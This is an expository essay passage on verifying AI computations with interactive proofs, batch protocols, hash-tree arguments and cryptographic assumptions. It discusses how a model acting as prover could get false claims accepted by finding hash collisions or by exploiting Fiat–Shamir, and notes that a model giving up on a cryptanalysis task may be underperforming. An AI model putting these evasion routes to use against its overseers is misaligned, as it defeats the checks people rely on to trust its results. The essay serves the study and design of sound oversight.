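The same problem affects the recorded chain of thought. A proof that a model wrote each token does not show that its reasoning is correct, since a model can make a mistake while running as its developer intended. The overseer would need a program that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. Such programs exist for formal mathematical proofs, and if the check for one line is shallow, a program can check a million lines in parallel. For most other reasoning, a step is valid only if a competent person would accept it.

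In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, in which human judgment decides whether each passage is correct. Classical interactive proofs assume that the computation already has an exact mathematical definition, so they can't check this directly. (The single-prover protocols that Chen and colleagues propose for such tasks also need more rounds as the depth grows, if they are to be sound against unlimited provers.)

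A developer could train a classifier to imitate lawyers and use GKR to prove that the classifier approved every passage. The claim would be shallow and the proof reliable. But if the classifier had learned to accept a clause that a lawyer would strike out, the proof would show only that the classifier accepted the clause.

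## Is it enough to restrict claims to computations that use little memory?

One prover can also prove the results of very deep computations if those computations use little memory. In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum gave a protocol for polynomial-time computations whose working memory is slightly less than the square root of the input length, with a verifier that runs in near-linear time. For an input of a million symbols, that allows only about a thousand bits of memory. Later protocols allow more memory and longer runs, but their verifiers take much longer than near-linear time. The restriction allows some long calculations by ordinary programs, but it excludes most work in which an AI agent builds up files, notes or a database.

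### Cutting the run into segments

Suppose a prover claims that a program ends in a certain snapshot after T = 2⁶⁰ steps. As in the halving debate, a snapshot contains everything that determines what the program does next. The prover can state 1,023 evenly spaced intermediate snapshots, which divide the run into 1,024 segments of 2⁵⁰ steps each. If the final snapshot is false, at least one segment is false, meaning that running the program for 2⁵⁰ steps from the segment's first snapshot doesn't produce its last.

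In a debate, the rival points out the false segment. A verifier without a rival would have to check all 1,024 segments, and 1,024 × 2⁵⁰ is 2⁶⁰, so it would save no work.

Cutting up the run therefore helps only if the verifier can batch the claims, meaning check many together in less time than it would take to check each separately. Goldreich uses the theorem IP = PSPACE to show that batching is possible in principle. The theorem's protocol lets a verifier check a computation that uses s bits of memory in time proportional to about s⁴. One machine could run k such computations in turn, reusing the same memory and adding only about log k bits to keep its place. The verifier can then check the whole batch as one computation, in time proportional to about (s + log k)⁴. If s is 1,000, checking a million claims takes only about 8% longer than checking one.

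The honest prover in that protocol needs exponential time, so nobody could use it. Since 2016, researchers have looked for ways to batch claims with an efficient honest prover.

### Turning one lie into many errors

Batching is easy when many of the claims are false. A random sample of 5,000 claims from a million will miss every false one less than 1% of the time if 1,000 are false, but 99.5% of the time if only one is. A dishonest prover needs only one false segment, so the protocol has to make that segment cause errors in many places.

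It does this partly with checksums. A checksum is a short summary of a long list, and the simplest kind records whether the list contains an odd or even number of ones. Once a prover has sent this checksum for the list 1, 0, 1, 1, it must change at least two entries to get a different list that matches. With a longer checksum of 2d numbers, any two different lists that match it differ in at least 2d + 1 places. For a list of a million entries, a checksum of 2,000 numbers therefore forces the prover to change at least 2,001 entries.

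In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen and colleagues call this committing "in a weak sense". Many lists match the same checksum, so the prover hasn't fixed its list completely. But switching to another matching list would require changing many entries, which a random sample can detect.

The other tool is an interactive proof of proximity. A prover helps a verifier decide whether a very long string has some property, and the verifier reads only a few of the string's entries. The verifier only has to reject strings that are far from having the property, meaning that more than d entries would have to change, because it reads so little that it could easily miss a single wrong entry. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2020 protocol by Guy and Ron Rothblum does this for properties that a shallow circuit can check. For a string of length N, the prover and verifier exchange about d symbols and the verifier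 reads about N/d entries, up to logarithmic factors. With a million entries and d = 1,000, both numbers are about 1,000.

Batching also requires that each claim has essentially one acceptable proof. If several proofs were valid, a prover whose answers differed from the expected ones might still be telling the truth. Researchers call an interactive proof unambiguous if, at every point, at most one reply leaves the prover with a good chance of success. Deterministic programs suit this requirement because the starting snapshot fixes all the later ones. Some restriction is probably unavoidable. Berger and colleagues cite a 2024 result that if every problem in NP had an efficient batch proof, all of them would have proofs that hide which of several solutions the prover knows. Theorists doubt that this is possible.

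### What the 2016 protocol allows

Reingold and colleagues cut the run into about n^δ segments, where δ is a small positive number, and batch the claims about them. The proof for each segment applies the same method to shorter segments, until the segments are easy to check. Each level shortens the segments by a factor of about n^δ, so a run of n³ steps needs about 3/δ levels, however long the input is.

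As Goldreich summarises the theorem, the verifier takes near-linear time to process the input, plus about s² × n^δ steps, where s is the program's working memory, not counting the read-only input. *The Power of Distributed Verifiers in Interactive Proofs* (2018), which builds on the protocol, also describes it as having a constant number of rounds and an almost linear verifier.

The second part of the verifier's work stays below n only if s is less than √n. Goldreich's *Overview of the doubly-efficient interactive proof systems of RRR* gives the exact limit as n^0.499. For a million-symbol input, the limit is 986 bits of memory, enough to store about 50 numbers between one and a million.

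Even this limit overstates how much memory a program could use in practice. When s is n^0.499, s² is n^0.998, so δ can be at most 0.002. The number of rounds doesn't grow with the input, but the bound on it is exponential in 1/δ, which is at least 500 here. Ignoring the other factors in the exponent, the bound is about 10²¹⁷ rounds. If the program uses only n^0.4 bits, δ can be 0.2 and the same estimate falls to about 150 rounds, but a program with a million-symbol input can then use only about 250 bits of memory.

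The protocol can also handle programs that toss coins. The verifier tosses the coins and sends the results to the prover, which makes the program deterministic. Goldreich notes that a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a long one, can first reduce the number of coins to about the length of the input.

### Longer runs

The 2016 method also works for some computations that take longer than polynomial time, if the verifier is allowed polynomial time and the program is allowed polynomial memory. Later protocols extended this range.

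| Protocol | Longest running time | What it batches |
|---|---|---|
| Reingold and colleagues, 2016 | n^((log n)^δ), for some small δ | Interactive proofs |
| Berger and colleagues, 2025 | n^O(√(log n / log log n)) | Interactive proofs |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | n^O(log n) | Segments of the run |

All three ranges include every polynomial running time, so the wider ranges in later rows add no problems from P. For problems in P, the newer protocols matter because they are simpler or batch more efficiently.

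The 2016 protocol runs the proofs for all k claims side by side and sends only checksums of the prover's replies. To test the replies, the verifier checks a few places in each of the k proofs, so it has to read at least k bits. Berger and colleagues avoided this by having the prover use the GKR protocol for shallow circuits to show that the replies behind the checksums would pass the test. Communication then grows with a power of log k instead of with k.

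Another problem arises after the verifier has reduced the batch to a smaller sample. By then the prover has seen all the verifier's random questions and could look for false replies that happen to satisfy them. The verifier therefore goes back to each earlier round and continues from there with new questions. A proof with ℓ rounds produces ℓ continuations. In the 2016 protocol, this made the proof about ℓ times longer each time the parties repeated the reduction. Berger and colleagues instead treat the continuations as extra claims in the batch, and the next reduction removes the excess.

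### The 2026 protocol

Chen and colleagues batch the segments of the run directly instead of combining whole interactive proofs. At any point, the prover is defending k claims of the form "the program goes from this snapshot to that one in T steps". It starts with one claim, about the whole run.

Imagine a table with one row for each claim. A row contains the starting snapshot, λ − 1 evenly spaced snapshots from the middle, and the final snapshot, so it cuts the claim into λ segments. When k is large, the prover never sends the whole table. The protocol has four steps:

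1. The prover sends a checksum for every column. Two different tables that match the checksums must differ in at least 2d + 1 rows.
2. The table contains kλ segments, each T/λ steps long. The two parties run the same protocol on these shorter claims, but they leave out the last check, in which the verifier would read the snapshots. This gives the verifier a condition that the table has to satisfy. A table with a false segment will very probably not satisfy it.
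3. The prover uses a proof of proximity to show that the table matches the checksums and satisfies the condition. This leaves the verifier with about k/d of the rows and a new condition on their contents.
4. The parties run the protocol again on the claims in those rows. This time the prover also has to show that the snapshots in the middle satisfy the new condition.

The second step shortens the segments that the claims cover, and the fourth reduces the number of claims. When the segments are short enough, they are also shallow, so the parties use GKR. When only a few claims are left, the prover can send their snapshots in full.

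To see why the protocol is sound, suppose that at least one of the k claims is false. The true table is the one an observer would get by running the program from each starting snapshot. Its middle snapshots are all correct, even in the row of the false claim. The checksums that the dishonest prover sends fall into two cases.

- No table within d rows of the true one matches them. The true table is then far from anything that could pass the proof of proximity.
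- Some table within d rows of the true one matches them. There can be only one, because two such tables would differ from each other in at most 2d rows, and matching tables differ in at least 2d + 1. The prover has therefore fixed this table without sending it. The verifier also checks that its first and last columns contain the claimed snapshots. One of the claims is false, so at least one segment in its row must be false, and the table very probably fails the condition from the second step. Once again, nothing close to the true table can pass.

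In both cases, a single false claim puts the true table more than d rows away from every table that would pass. The proof of proximity then very probably leaves a condition that the true snapshots in the chosen rows don't satisfy, so the prover starts the fourth step still defending something false, but about fewer claims. The process continues until the claims are short or few enough for the verifier to check.

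The prover has to send the checksums before it sees the random choices that produce the condition. If it saw them first, it might find a false table that satisfied that particular condition.

### How much work is left for the verifier?

Each run of the protocol starts two smaller ones, so the total work depends on how fast the segments shrink. If λ is large, a few rounds of cutting are enough, but each row contains many snapshots. If λ is small, the rows are short, but the number of smaller runs grows quickly. Chen and colleagues balance row length against the number of runs by setting λ to about 2^√(log T), which leads to the factor 2^√(log T) in the verifier's time. The honest prover's time is polynomial in T.

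For T = 2⁶⁰, √(log T) is about 7.75 and 2^√(log T) is about 215, so about eight rounds of cutting are enough to reach single steps.

But 215 is only the value of 2^√(log T). In the full theorem, the verifier's time is proportional to S² times an unspecified constant power of that value, where S is the length of a snapshot. The cube of 215 is about ten million, and its eighth power is more than 2⁶⁰.

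The settings in the formal proof also suit much longer runs than this one. For a one-in-a-billion chance of accepting a false claim, they make λ about 1,760 and d more than 400 million. The protocol uses checksums only for batches of at least d² claims, which is nearly 2 × 10¹⁷. Cutting 2⁶⁰ steps into segments short enough for GKR produces only about a tenth as many claims, so the prover would send every snapshot in full and the verifier would do more work than the original run. Better settings may exist, but the theorem describes how the work grows for very large T and doesn't offer a practical way to check a run of 2⁶⁰ steps.

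The bound on the verifier's time in this protocol is also polynomial but not near-linear. The starting snapshot contains the input, so S is at least n and the bound is at least n². For a million-symbol input, S² is at least 10¹². A computer running a billion steps per second would take about 17 minutes for 10¹² steps, or two and a half days if the other factor in the bound were exactly 215. The original run would take about 36 years on the same computer, so a verifier like this could still be useful. But an overseer limited to near-linear time has to rely on the 2016 protocol, which limits memory to n^0.499 bits.

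A debate between two rivals takes the verifier much less work. With halving, it needs about S log T steps, which for S = 10⁶ and T = 2⁶⁰ is 6 × 10⁷, or less than a tenth of a second. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the roughly S² steps of the 2016 protocol and note that nobody knows whether S steps would be enough with one prover. Goldreich lists much the same question as an open problem, and the space bound doesn't rule out such a protocol. If one exists, a single prover could convince a near-linear verifier of the result of any fast computation that uses near-linear memory, and a public debate can't cover more computations than that.

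The next table uses S² and S log T to estimate how long a program must run, at a billion steps per second, before it takes less work to check than to run. The estimates omit constant factors and, for the single prover, the factors that depend on T or n, so the real times would be longer.

| Memory used by the program | With two rivals | With one prover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte | 0.14 milliseconds | 0.06 seconds |
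| 1 megabyte | 0.2 seconds | 18 hours |
| 1 gigabyte | 5 minutes | 2,000 years |

Most programs that use a gigabyte of memory finish in far less than 2,000 years, so a single-prover proof of this kind saves the overseer no time on them.

### What counts as an agent's memory?

For a language model that only reads and writes text, memory corresponds to the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size with a context window of length s can solve the same problems as a computer with about s cells of memory.

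Their construction is slow, because the model may have to write about s tokens to simulate one step of the computer. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) points out that this is far more than the amount of reasoning seen in practice. It gives a construction with a window of about the same length, but the number of tokens per step grows only as s raised to a power that can be as close to zero as one likes. A model can therefore carry out a long computation that uses little memory as a long chain of thought in a short window, if it keeps dropping text it no longer needs.

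An agent might write a billion tokens but keep only the latest 100,000 in its context window, including summaries of its earlier work. At 18 bits per token, which is enough for a vocabulary of about 260,000, a snapshot of the window has length S = 1.8 million bits, so S² is about 3 × 10¹². But the agent's developer can save everything the agent writes, and this log is only 1.8 × 10¹⁰ bits long, about 1/180 of S². The prover can then use GKR on the log, as with any recorded chain of thought. A proof based on low memory would take less computation only if the agent wrote more than about 180 billion tokens.

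So for the text that agents write, keeping a log is usually better than relying on a small window. Low-memory proofs are more useful for the programs that agents run, because a log of every operation would be as long as the run itself. Some of these programs run for a very long time using very little memory. For example, a program might test billions of numbers for a counterexample to a conjecture while storing only its current position, or simulate the orbits of a few planets over millions of years.

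An agent with tools has much more memory than its context window. Anything it can write and later read again is part of the snapshot, including its notes, temporary files, the code it is editing and any database it updates. Otherwise the snapshot wouldn't determine what happens next. If an agent has a window of 100,000 tokens but edits a gigabyte of files, its memory is a gigabyte.

In the 2016 protocol, files that the agent reads but never changes can count as input, so they don't add to s². The verifier still has to read them, but this takes only near-linear time. A data analysis program that computes a few averages from a terabyte of fixed measurements therefore uses little memory. If it first builds a sorted copy or an index of the data, its memory use grows with the size of that copy or index. It can sometimes avoid storing either by rereading the data whenever it needs something, but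 then the honest prover has to do more work.

The restriction rules out computations whose state is large and keeps changing, such as the climate simulation and the eight-billion-parameter training run discussed earlier. It also rules out many searches, because they keep a growing list of the possibilities already tried. A large software project is a problem too if the agent has to change many files that depend on one another.

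An overseer can sometimes divide such a job into smaller ones. If an agent runs 1,000 separate analyses of the same fixed dataset, the memory limit applies to each analysis rather than to their total, and the overseer can check them as a batch. This doesn't work if each analysis changes the data that the next one uses, because the snapshot then has to include the changed data.

Web pages can count as input if the developer saves a copy of everything the agent reads. The verifier then checks the computation against that copy, though this doesn't show that the pages were accurate or that the agent chose the right ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat search results and responses from other software, like human judgments, as answers from an oracle. If the verifier has no fixed copy of those answers, the proofs in this section don't apply, however little memory the agent uses.

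## Can cryptographic assumptions take the place of unconditional proof?

Cryptographic assumptions can replace unconditional proof for every problem in P, as long as the prover cannot solve certain problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. An argument is a proof system that is sound only against provers with limited computing power. It lets a verifier running in near-linear time check any polynomial-time computation, regardless of its depth or memory use, without a rival prover. The best-known argument relies only on a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. None of the main AI attacks published in 2026 breaks a modern hash function in this way. But AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in other cryptography, and an AI system under oversight would benefit from breaking the hash function used to check it.

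### Kilian's protocol

Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol lets the verifier check a fixed transcript by reading a small part of it, as in a debate with cross-examination, but without a rival debater to point out the error. The prover encodes the transcript as in the PCP theorem, so reading three randomly chosen bits is enough for a useful test.

The encoded string is longer than the run itself, so the verifier doesn't have time even to receive it. Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, remarks that such strings would solve the whole problem of delegation if communication and storage were free. Kilian's prover sends a fingerprint of the string instead. The protocol takes four messages:

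1. The verifier picks a hash function at random from a large family and tells the prover which one.
2. The prover makes the encoded string the bottom row of a hash tree and sends the single hash at the top, called the root.
3. The verifier sends some random positions in the string.
4. The prover sends the bits at those positions, along with the hashes that connect each of them to the root. The verifier recomputes the hashes and tests the bits.

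### A tree with eight leaves

Suppose a program adds 3, 5, 4 and 6, and the prover falsely claims that the total is 19. The prover puts the four inputs and four running totals in the leaves of a tree: 3, 5, 4, 6, 3, 8, 13, 19. It hashes the leaves in pairs to get four hashes, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes those two together to get the root R. Let H(x, y) be the hash of x and y together, h₅₆ the hash of leaves 5 and 6, and so on.

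To open leaf 7, which holds the third running total, the prover sends 13, its neighbour 19, and the hashes h₅₆ and h₁₂₃₄. The verifier computes H(13, 19) to get h₇₈, then H(h₅₆, h₇₈) to get h₅₆₇₈, then H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈), and checks that the result is R.

The prover would like to say 13 when the verifier checks the last addition (13 + 6 = 19) and 12 when it checks the one before (8 + 4 = 12). But the verifier already has R, so an opening that starts from 12 must lead to the same root as the one that starts from 13. The two calculations begin with different numbers and end with the same one, so they must meet somewhere:

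- 12 and its supposed neighbour may have the same hash as 13 and 19.
- If not, the two versions of h₇₈ differ, but the next step may give the same h₅₆₇₈.
- If not, the two versions of h₅₆₇₈ differ, but the last step still gives R.

In each case, two different inputs have the same hash. Cryptographers call this a collision, and a hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find one in feasible time.

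This tree holds a plain transcript only to show how the hashes work. In the real protocol, the leaves hold the encoded version.

For a run of 2³⁰ steps, suppose the encoded string has 2⁴⁰ bits and each three-bit test catches a false claim half the time. Thirty tests leave a cheating prover about a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. The tests read 90 positions, and the prover sends 40 hashes of 256 bits to open each one, or about 115 kilobytes in total. For a run of 2⁶⁰ steps with an encoded string of 2⁷⁰ bits, it sends about 200 kilobytes. The program's memory and depth don't affect these figures. The verifier also needs near-linear time to process the input. The honest prover's time is polynomial in T, though in practice a proof takes far more computing than the run.

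### Why cheating requires a collision

Suppose a prover often convinces the verifier of a false claim. Someone who controls the prover could rerun it many times from just after it sent the root, asking about different positions each time, and record the answers. If all the answers fit a single string, that string passes the random tests more often than the PCP theorem allows for a false claim. Otherwise the prover has opened some position in two ways, and the two openings contain a collision. A prover that often cheats successfully can therefore be used to find collisions. This may take at least as many runs of the prover as the string has bits, so a cautious overseer picks a hash function that can resist far more computing power than the prover has.

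Collisions always exist because there are more possible inputs than 256-bit hashes. A prover with unlimited computing power could find collisions and pass every test even with a false claim, so the space bound doesn't apply to this protocol.

A real prover has to find collisions by computation. For a good 256-bit hash function, the best general method is to hash about 2¹²⁸ inputs until two results match. A machine computing 10¹⁸ hashes per second would need about ten trillion years. The verifier picks the function from a family because any single function has collisions that a prover could, in principle, have memorised.

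### Other assumptions

Three later arguments rely on different assumptions. In 2014, Yael Kalai, Ran Raz and Ron Rothblum assumed that secure private information retrieval is possible. In 2021, Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin assumed that the learning with errors problem is hard, and in 2023, Noga Amit and Guy Rothblum assumed that one-way functions exist.

| Assumption | Argument | What it covers | Messages |
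|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-resistant hashing | Kilian | All of P | 4 |
| Private information retrieval | Kalai, Raz and Rothblum | All of P | 2 |
| Learning with errors | Choudhuri, Jain and Jin | All of P | 1, after a public setup |
| One-way functions | Amit and Rothblum | Computations of limited depth | A fixed number |

Private information retrieval lets a user fetch one entry from a database while hiding from the database's owner which entry it was. A verifier can use it in place of the separate copies used in cross-examination. Two provers that can't communicate can convince a verifier that runs in near-linear time of the result of any polynomial-time computation by answering one short question each. With private information retrieval, the verifier can instead send both questions to a single prover, hidden under different keys, and the prover works out each answer without seeing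 the question.

Researchers proposed this in 1999 without a proof, and Kalai explains why it can fail. The encryption prevents each answer from revealing the other question, but the two answers can still be linked. Suppose each prover receives a random bit and replies with a bit, and they win if their replies differ exactly when both questions are 1. Provers in separate rooms win at most three times out of four. Linked replies could win every time, even though each reply on its own would look random. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum designed a set of questions that exposes false claims even if the answers are linked. Checking the resulting proof requires the secret keys, which an overseer has to keep from the model.

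Learning with errors is the problem of solving a large system of linear equations when every equation is slightly wrong. Without the errors, school algebra solves n equations in about n³ steps. With them, the best known methods take time that grows roughly exponentially with n. In 2018, Kalai listed as an open question whether any standard assumption gives one-message proofs for all of P that anyone can check. Choudhuri, Jain and Jin showed that assuming that learning with errors is hard is enough. Once someone publishes a string of setup data, a model can attach a short proof to each of its results, and an auditor can check the proof later without questioning the model.

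A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all cryptography requires such functions to exist, so assuming that they do is the safest of the four assumptions, but it also achieves the least. GKR already handles shallow computations without any assumption, and the verifier's work in Amit and Rothblum's argument still grows with depth. Their argument improves on GKR by using a fixed number of rounds, which removes the long delays of a GKR proof for a very deep circuit but leaves the verifier with a very large amount of data to process.

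### When the prover is the codebreaker

Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and proving any one of them would also prove that P and NP are different. The evidence for them is that many people have tried to break them and failed. Kalai describes the usual standard for arguments as security against cheaters "at least as powerful as honest parties". That standard is reassuring in cloud computing, because a company that could find collisions in a standard hash function would have more profitable uses for them than faking a customer's results.

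An overseer of advanced AI is in a worse position, because the prover may be a better codebreaker than the people who tested the cryptography. The overseer again has to estimate the model's strength, which unconditional soundness was supposed to make unnecessary. The estimate is at least narrower, and it is easier to study whether a model can find a collision in one hash function than whether it can mislead a person about months of research.

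If the estimate is wrong and a model can find collisions efficiently, it can get any false claim accepted, and its proofs will look exactly like proofs of true claims.

### What AI systems had broken by December 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was then a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one non-specialist researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. At a billion operations per second, the expected time drops from 585 years to less than five minutes. The larger versions are still impractical to attack because the new method also takes exponential time.

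The HAWK attack uses a symmetry in the particular lattice, or grid of points, that HAWK uses. It doesn't apply to other lattice schemes or to hash functions, so it doesn't affect any of the four assumptions in the table. A second attack works on 7 of the 10 rounds of the AES-128 cipher but doesn't break the full cipher. The results closest to Kilian's protocol speed up attacks on two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, by less than ten times. SHA-1 has been considered unsafe for years, but Poseidon was designed for use inside argument systems. Making an attack ten times faster lowers a 128-bit security level by only a little over three bits.

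How Anthropic got the AES result matters more to an overseer than the result itself. At first Claude wouldn't work on the problem and wrote that there was "nothing easy to find". After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, Claude rewrote its own setup and began to make progress. If an overseer asked a model to break a hash function and the model gave up, that would be weak evidence that it couldn't break it.

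Anthropic's later findings on lattices bear on learning with errors. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a review group of cryptographers, distinguishes structured and unstructured forms of the problem. In the structured form, the equations follow a repeating pattern, which makes the cryptography faster. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some structured versions in about n^(log n) steps, far fewer than an exponential number for large n, though at the key sizes now in use it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. It reported no better quantum attack on the unstructured form, which Choudhuri, Jain and Jin use, and no better attack on either form with an ordinary computer. The theorem about arguments for P is therefore intact, but developers now have less reason to trust a version of such a system that uses structured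 equations for speed.

A third result is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a long list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0. The search for a hash collision can be written as a 3-SAT problem with about as many variables as the hash function's circuit has operations. If that circuit grows only in proportion to the length of the hash, finding collisions can't take fully exponential time. Kilian's protocol only needs it to take more than polynomial time, and the new algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time. The algorithm is also useless in practice. According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation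 of ETH*, OpenAI's version amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition written mostly by ChatGPT, uses the same kind of algorithm to attack structured equations on ordinary computers. The attack beats older methods only at astronomical sizes.

The most serious finding comes from a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, in which Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the algorithms. They described the weaknesses as mathematical and unrelated to the lattice results, and said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US standards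 for quantum-resistant cryptography. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

That exemption offers some reassurance about Kilian's protocol. One of the exempt standards is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, so a practical break of the main modern hash functions seems unlikely. This inference isn't certain, because the scheme was designed to stay secure even if someone found collisions. Many argument systems in commercial use rely on elliptic curves, which the new standards are meant to replace, so the statement gives an overseer good reason to worry about those systems.

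VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the US government had discussed the problem privately since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. An auditor who used the affected cryptography to check a new model during those months would have relied on an assumption that the model's developer already had reason to doubt.

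A model may be able to break a cryptographic scheme without solving the hard problem it relies on, if the scheme's designers made a mistake. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find faults in eight published constructions. One was a commitment scheme, which is meant to fix a value in advance, as a hash tree does. With probability one, a commitment made with it could be opened to every possible message. In all eight cases the underlying problem was still hard, and the fault was in the construction built on it. Hash trees are much simpler and better tested than these schemes, which is a good reason to prefer them.

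### Predicting the verifier's questions

Most argument systems in practical use have only one message. The prover generates the random questions itself by hashing its messages so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986. Silvio Micali applied it to Kilian's protocol in 1994. The security proof assumes that the hash function behaves like a black box that returns a random answer to each new query. Real hash functions are short public programs, and Kalai notes that some schemes are secure with the black box but insecure with any real hash function.

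For years, the known examples were artificial. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a standard argument based on GKR, of a kind already in practical use, has the same flaw. For any choice of hash function, they could construct a circuit and an accepted proof of a false claim about its output. Roughly speaking, the circuit contains a copy of the hash function, so it can compute which questions the prover will face and adjust its values to suit. The attack doesn't need a hash collision or unusual computing power.

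They could also rewrite any circuit as another that gives the same output on every input, then produce an accepted proof that the rewritten circuit gives whatever output they liked. Testing the program would therefore not reveal the trick. This is a particular danger with AI agents, which usually write the programs whose results they report. An overseer who uses one-message proofs should fix the program independently of the model, or use a system whose security proof doesn't need the black box, such as the argument by Choudhuri, Jain and Jin.

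Even with a perfect hash function, a one-message proof lets the prover try many versions in private before sending one. With 30 three-bit tests, a false claim passes about once in a billion attempts. For each attempt, the prover can change an unimportant bit of its string, recompute the root and see whether the claim passes the new tests. At ten million hashes per second, a billion attempts take little more than an hour. Chiesa and Yogev, in *Barriers for Succinct Arguments in the Random Oracle Model*, therefore use a stricter measure: a system has s bits of security if a prover that evaluates the hash function 2ˢ times still has at most a 2⁻ˢ chance of success. For s = 80, this example needs about 160 tests instead of 30, and the proof grows from 115 to about 610 kilobytes.

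### Can the overseer stay ahead?

The simplest remedy is for the verifier to ask its questions live. A prover that can't predict the questions can't use the Fiat–Shamir attack. It also gets one attempt at each claim instead of a billion, and the overseer sees every failure. This is easy to arrange when a developer is checking its own model, but less practical for a regulator or customer who wants to check a result months later. Live questions also don't stop a prover that can find collisions, because it can prepare several answers for the same position before it sends the root.

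Longer hashes make collisions harder to find. Doubling the hash from 256 to 512 bits raises the work of the general attack from 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶ operations, while the proof only doubles in size. If a discovery like the HAWK attack then halved the exponent, the attack would still take 2¹²⁸ operations. But lengthening the hash works only against attacks that still take exponential time. Against an attack of n^(log n) steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the work only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. Against an attack that takes polynomial time, no practical length is enough. Anthropic mentions a scheme that collapsed in this way, SIKE, another candidate for a US standard, which turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

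Arguments also have an advantage over encryption because their assumption needs to hold only while the check runs. An eavesdropper can store an encrypted message today and read it in 20 years, but learning to find collisions next year wouldn't undo a live check from this year, because the overseer has already seen the answers. If each check uses a fresh hash function, the prover must prepare its collisions between receiving the function and sending the root. If that takes 12 hours, an attack of 2⁶⁴ operations would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which a data centre can supply, while an attack of 2¹²⁸ operations would need nearly 10³⁴ per second, which no existing computer can reach.

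The time limit applies only to running an attack, though, so a model could have already worked out a general method for the whole family of hash functions during an earlier task, or learned it in training. The limit protects one-message proofs even less, because a model that learns to find collisions next year can then produce a false proof for an old claim, unless the overseer has kept a dated copy of the original proof.

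An overseer can also avoid depending on a single hash function by requiring every node of the tree to hold the outputs of two unrelated functions side by side. A collision then has to work for both functions at once, so the pair is at least as collision-resistant as the stronger one. This again doubles the size of the proof. CIRG recommends the same approach for encryption and signatures, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

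The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks AI attacks may leave us with "real confidence" in the problems that survive them, unless AI undermines all the hard problems or we live in "Minicrypt", Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. In Minicrypt, the arguments based on private information retrieval and learning with errors would fail, while Amit and Rothblum's would still work for shallow computations. Kilian's protocol would also work if that world had collision-resistant hash functions, which nobody has built from one-way functions alone.

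## What does it buy to let the prover work harder?

A near-linear verifier cannot check a problem that needs more than near-linear space, however long the honest prover works. Dropping the polynomial limit on the prover therefore adds at most problems that some low-memory algorithm already solves, and the known protocols for these are far too slow to use even on small problems. Allowing a larger but still polynomial overhead is more useful. In November 2026 Anthropic released a system that proves which language model wrote a reply, which takes about 72 times as much work as running the model. Whether that is too much depends on how often the overseer wants a proof and whether a model has to do this extra work during training.

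### When the prover needs exponential time

For a program with S bits of memory, the honest prover in the classical IP = PSPACE protocol needs about 2^(S log S) steps, or roughly 10²⁰⁰ when S is 100. The work grows exponentially because the protocol uses sum-check, in which each extra variable doubles the number of terms the prover has to add up.

For the 100-bit program, a machine running 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 10¹⁸² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. The program itself must stop or start repeating within about 10³⁰ steps.

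Restricting the protocol to smaller programs doesn't help, because the overseer can directly run any program small enough for the prover to handle. Even a prover that could somehow run for 10³⁰ steps could only handle programs with up to 22 bits of memory. A program that size has only about four million possible snapshots, and an ordinary computer can run it to the end in a few thousandths of a second.

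Later protocols greatly reduce the prover's work. Applying GKR to the table-squaring method reduces the 100-bit case to roughly 10⁹² steps. The 2026 protocol of Chen and colleagues avoids the exponential cost for runs of up to about n^(log n) steps. For a thousand-symbol input, that limit is about 10³⁰ steps, so the remaining gap concerns runs that nobody could carry out. Closing the gap with the older method of batching whole interactive proofs would require a batch proof of many claims that is barely longer than the proof of one. Chen and colleagues think their direct method is more promising.

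### Which problems could benefit?

For problems in P, letting the prover do superpolynomial work could help only if the problem has a fast algorithm and a separate, slow one that uses little memory. If a single algorithm runs fast and uses little memory, a polynomial-time prover is enough.

Problems that a multitape machine solves in n² steps are of this kind. For a million-symbol input, the low-memory algorithm needs about six million cells. Even if each cell held only one bit, the classical prover would need a number of steps about 40 million digits long. The verifier would need about 10²⁷ steps, because its time grows roughly as the fourth power of the memory. The fast algorithm solves the problem in 10¹² steps, so the overseer would do far better to run it alone.

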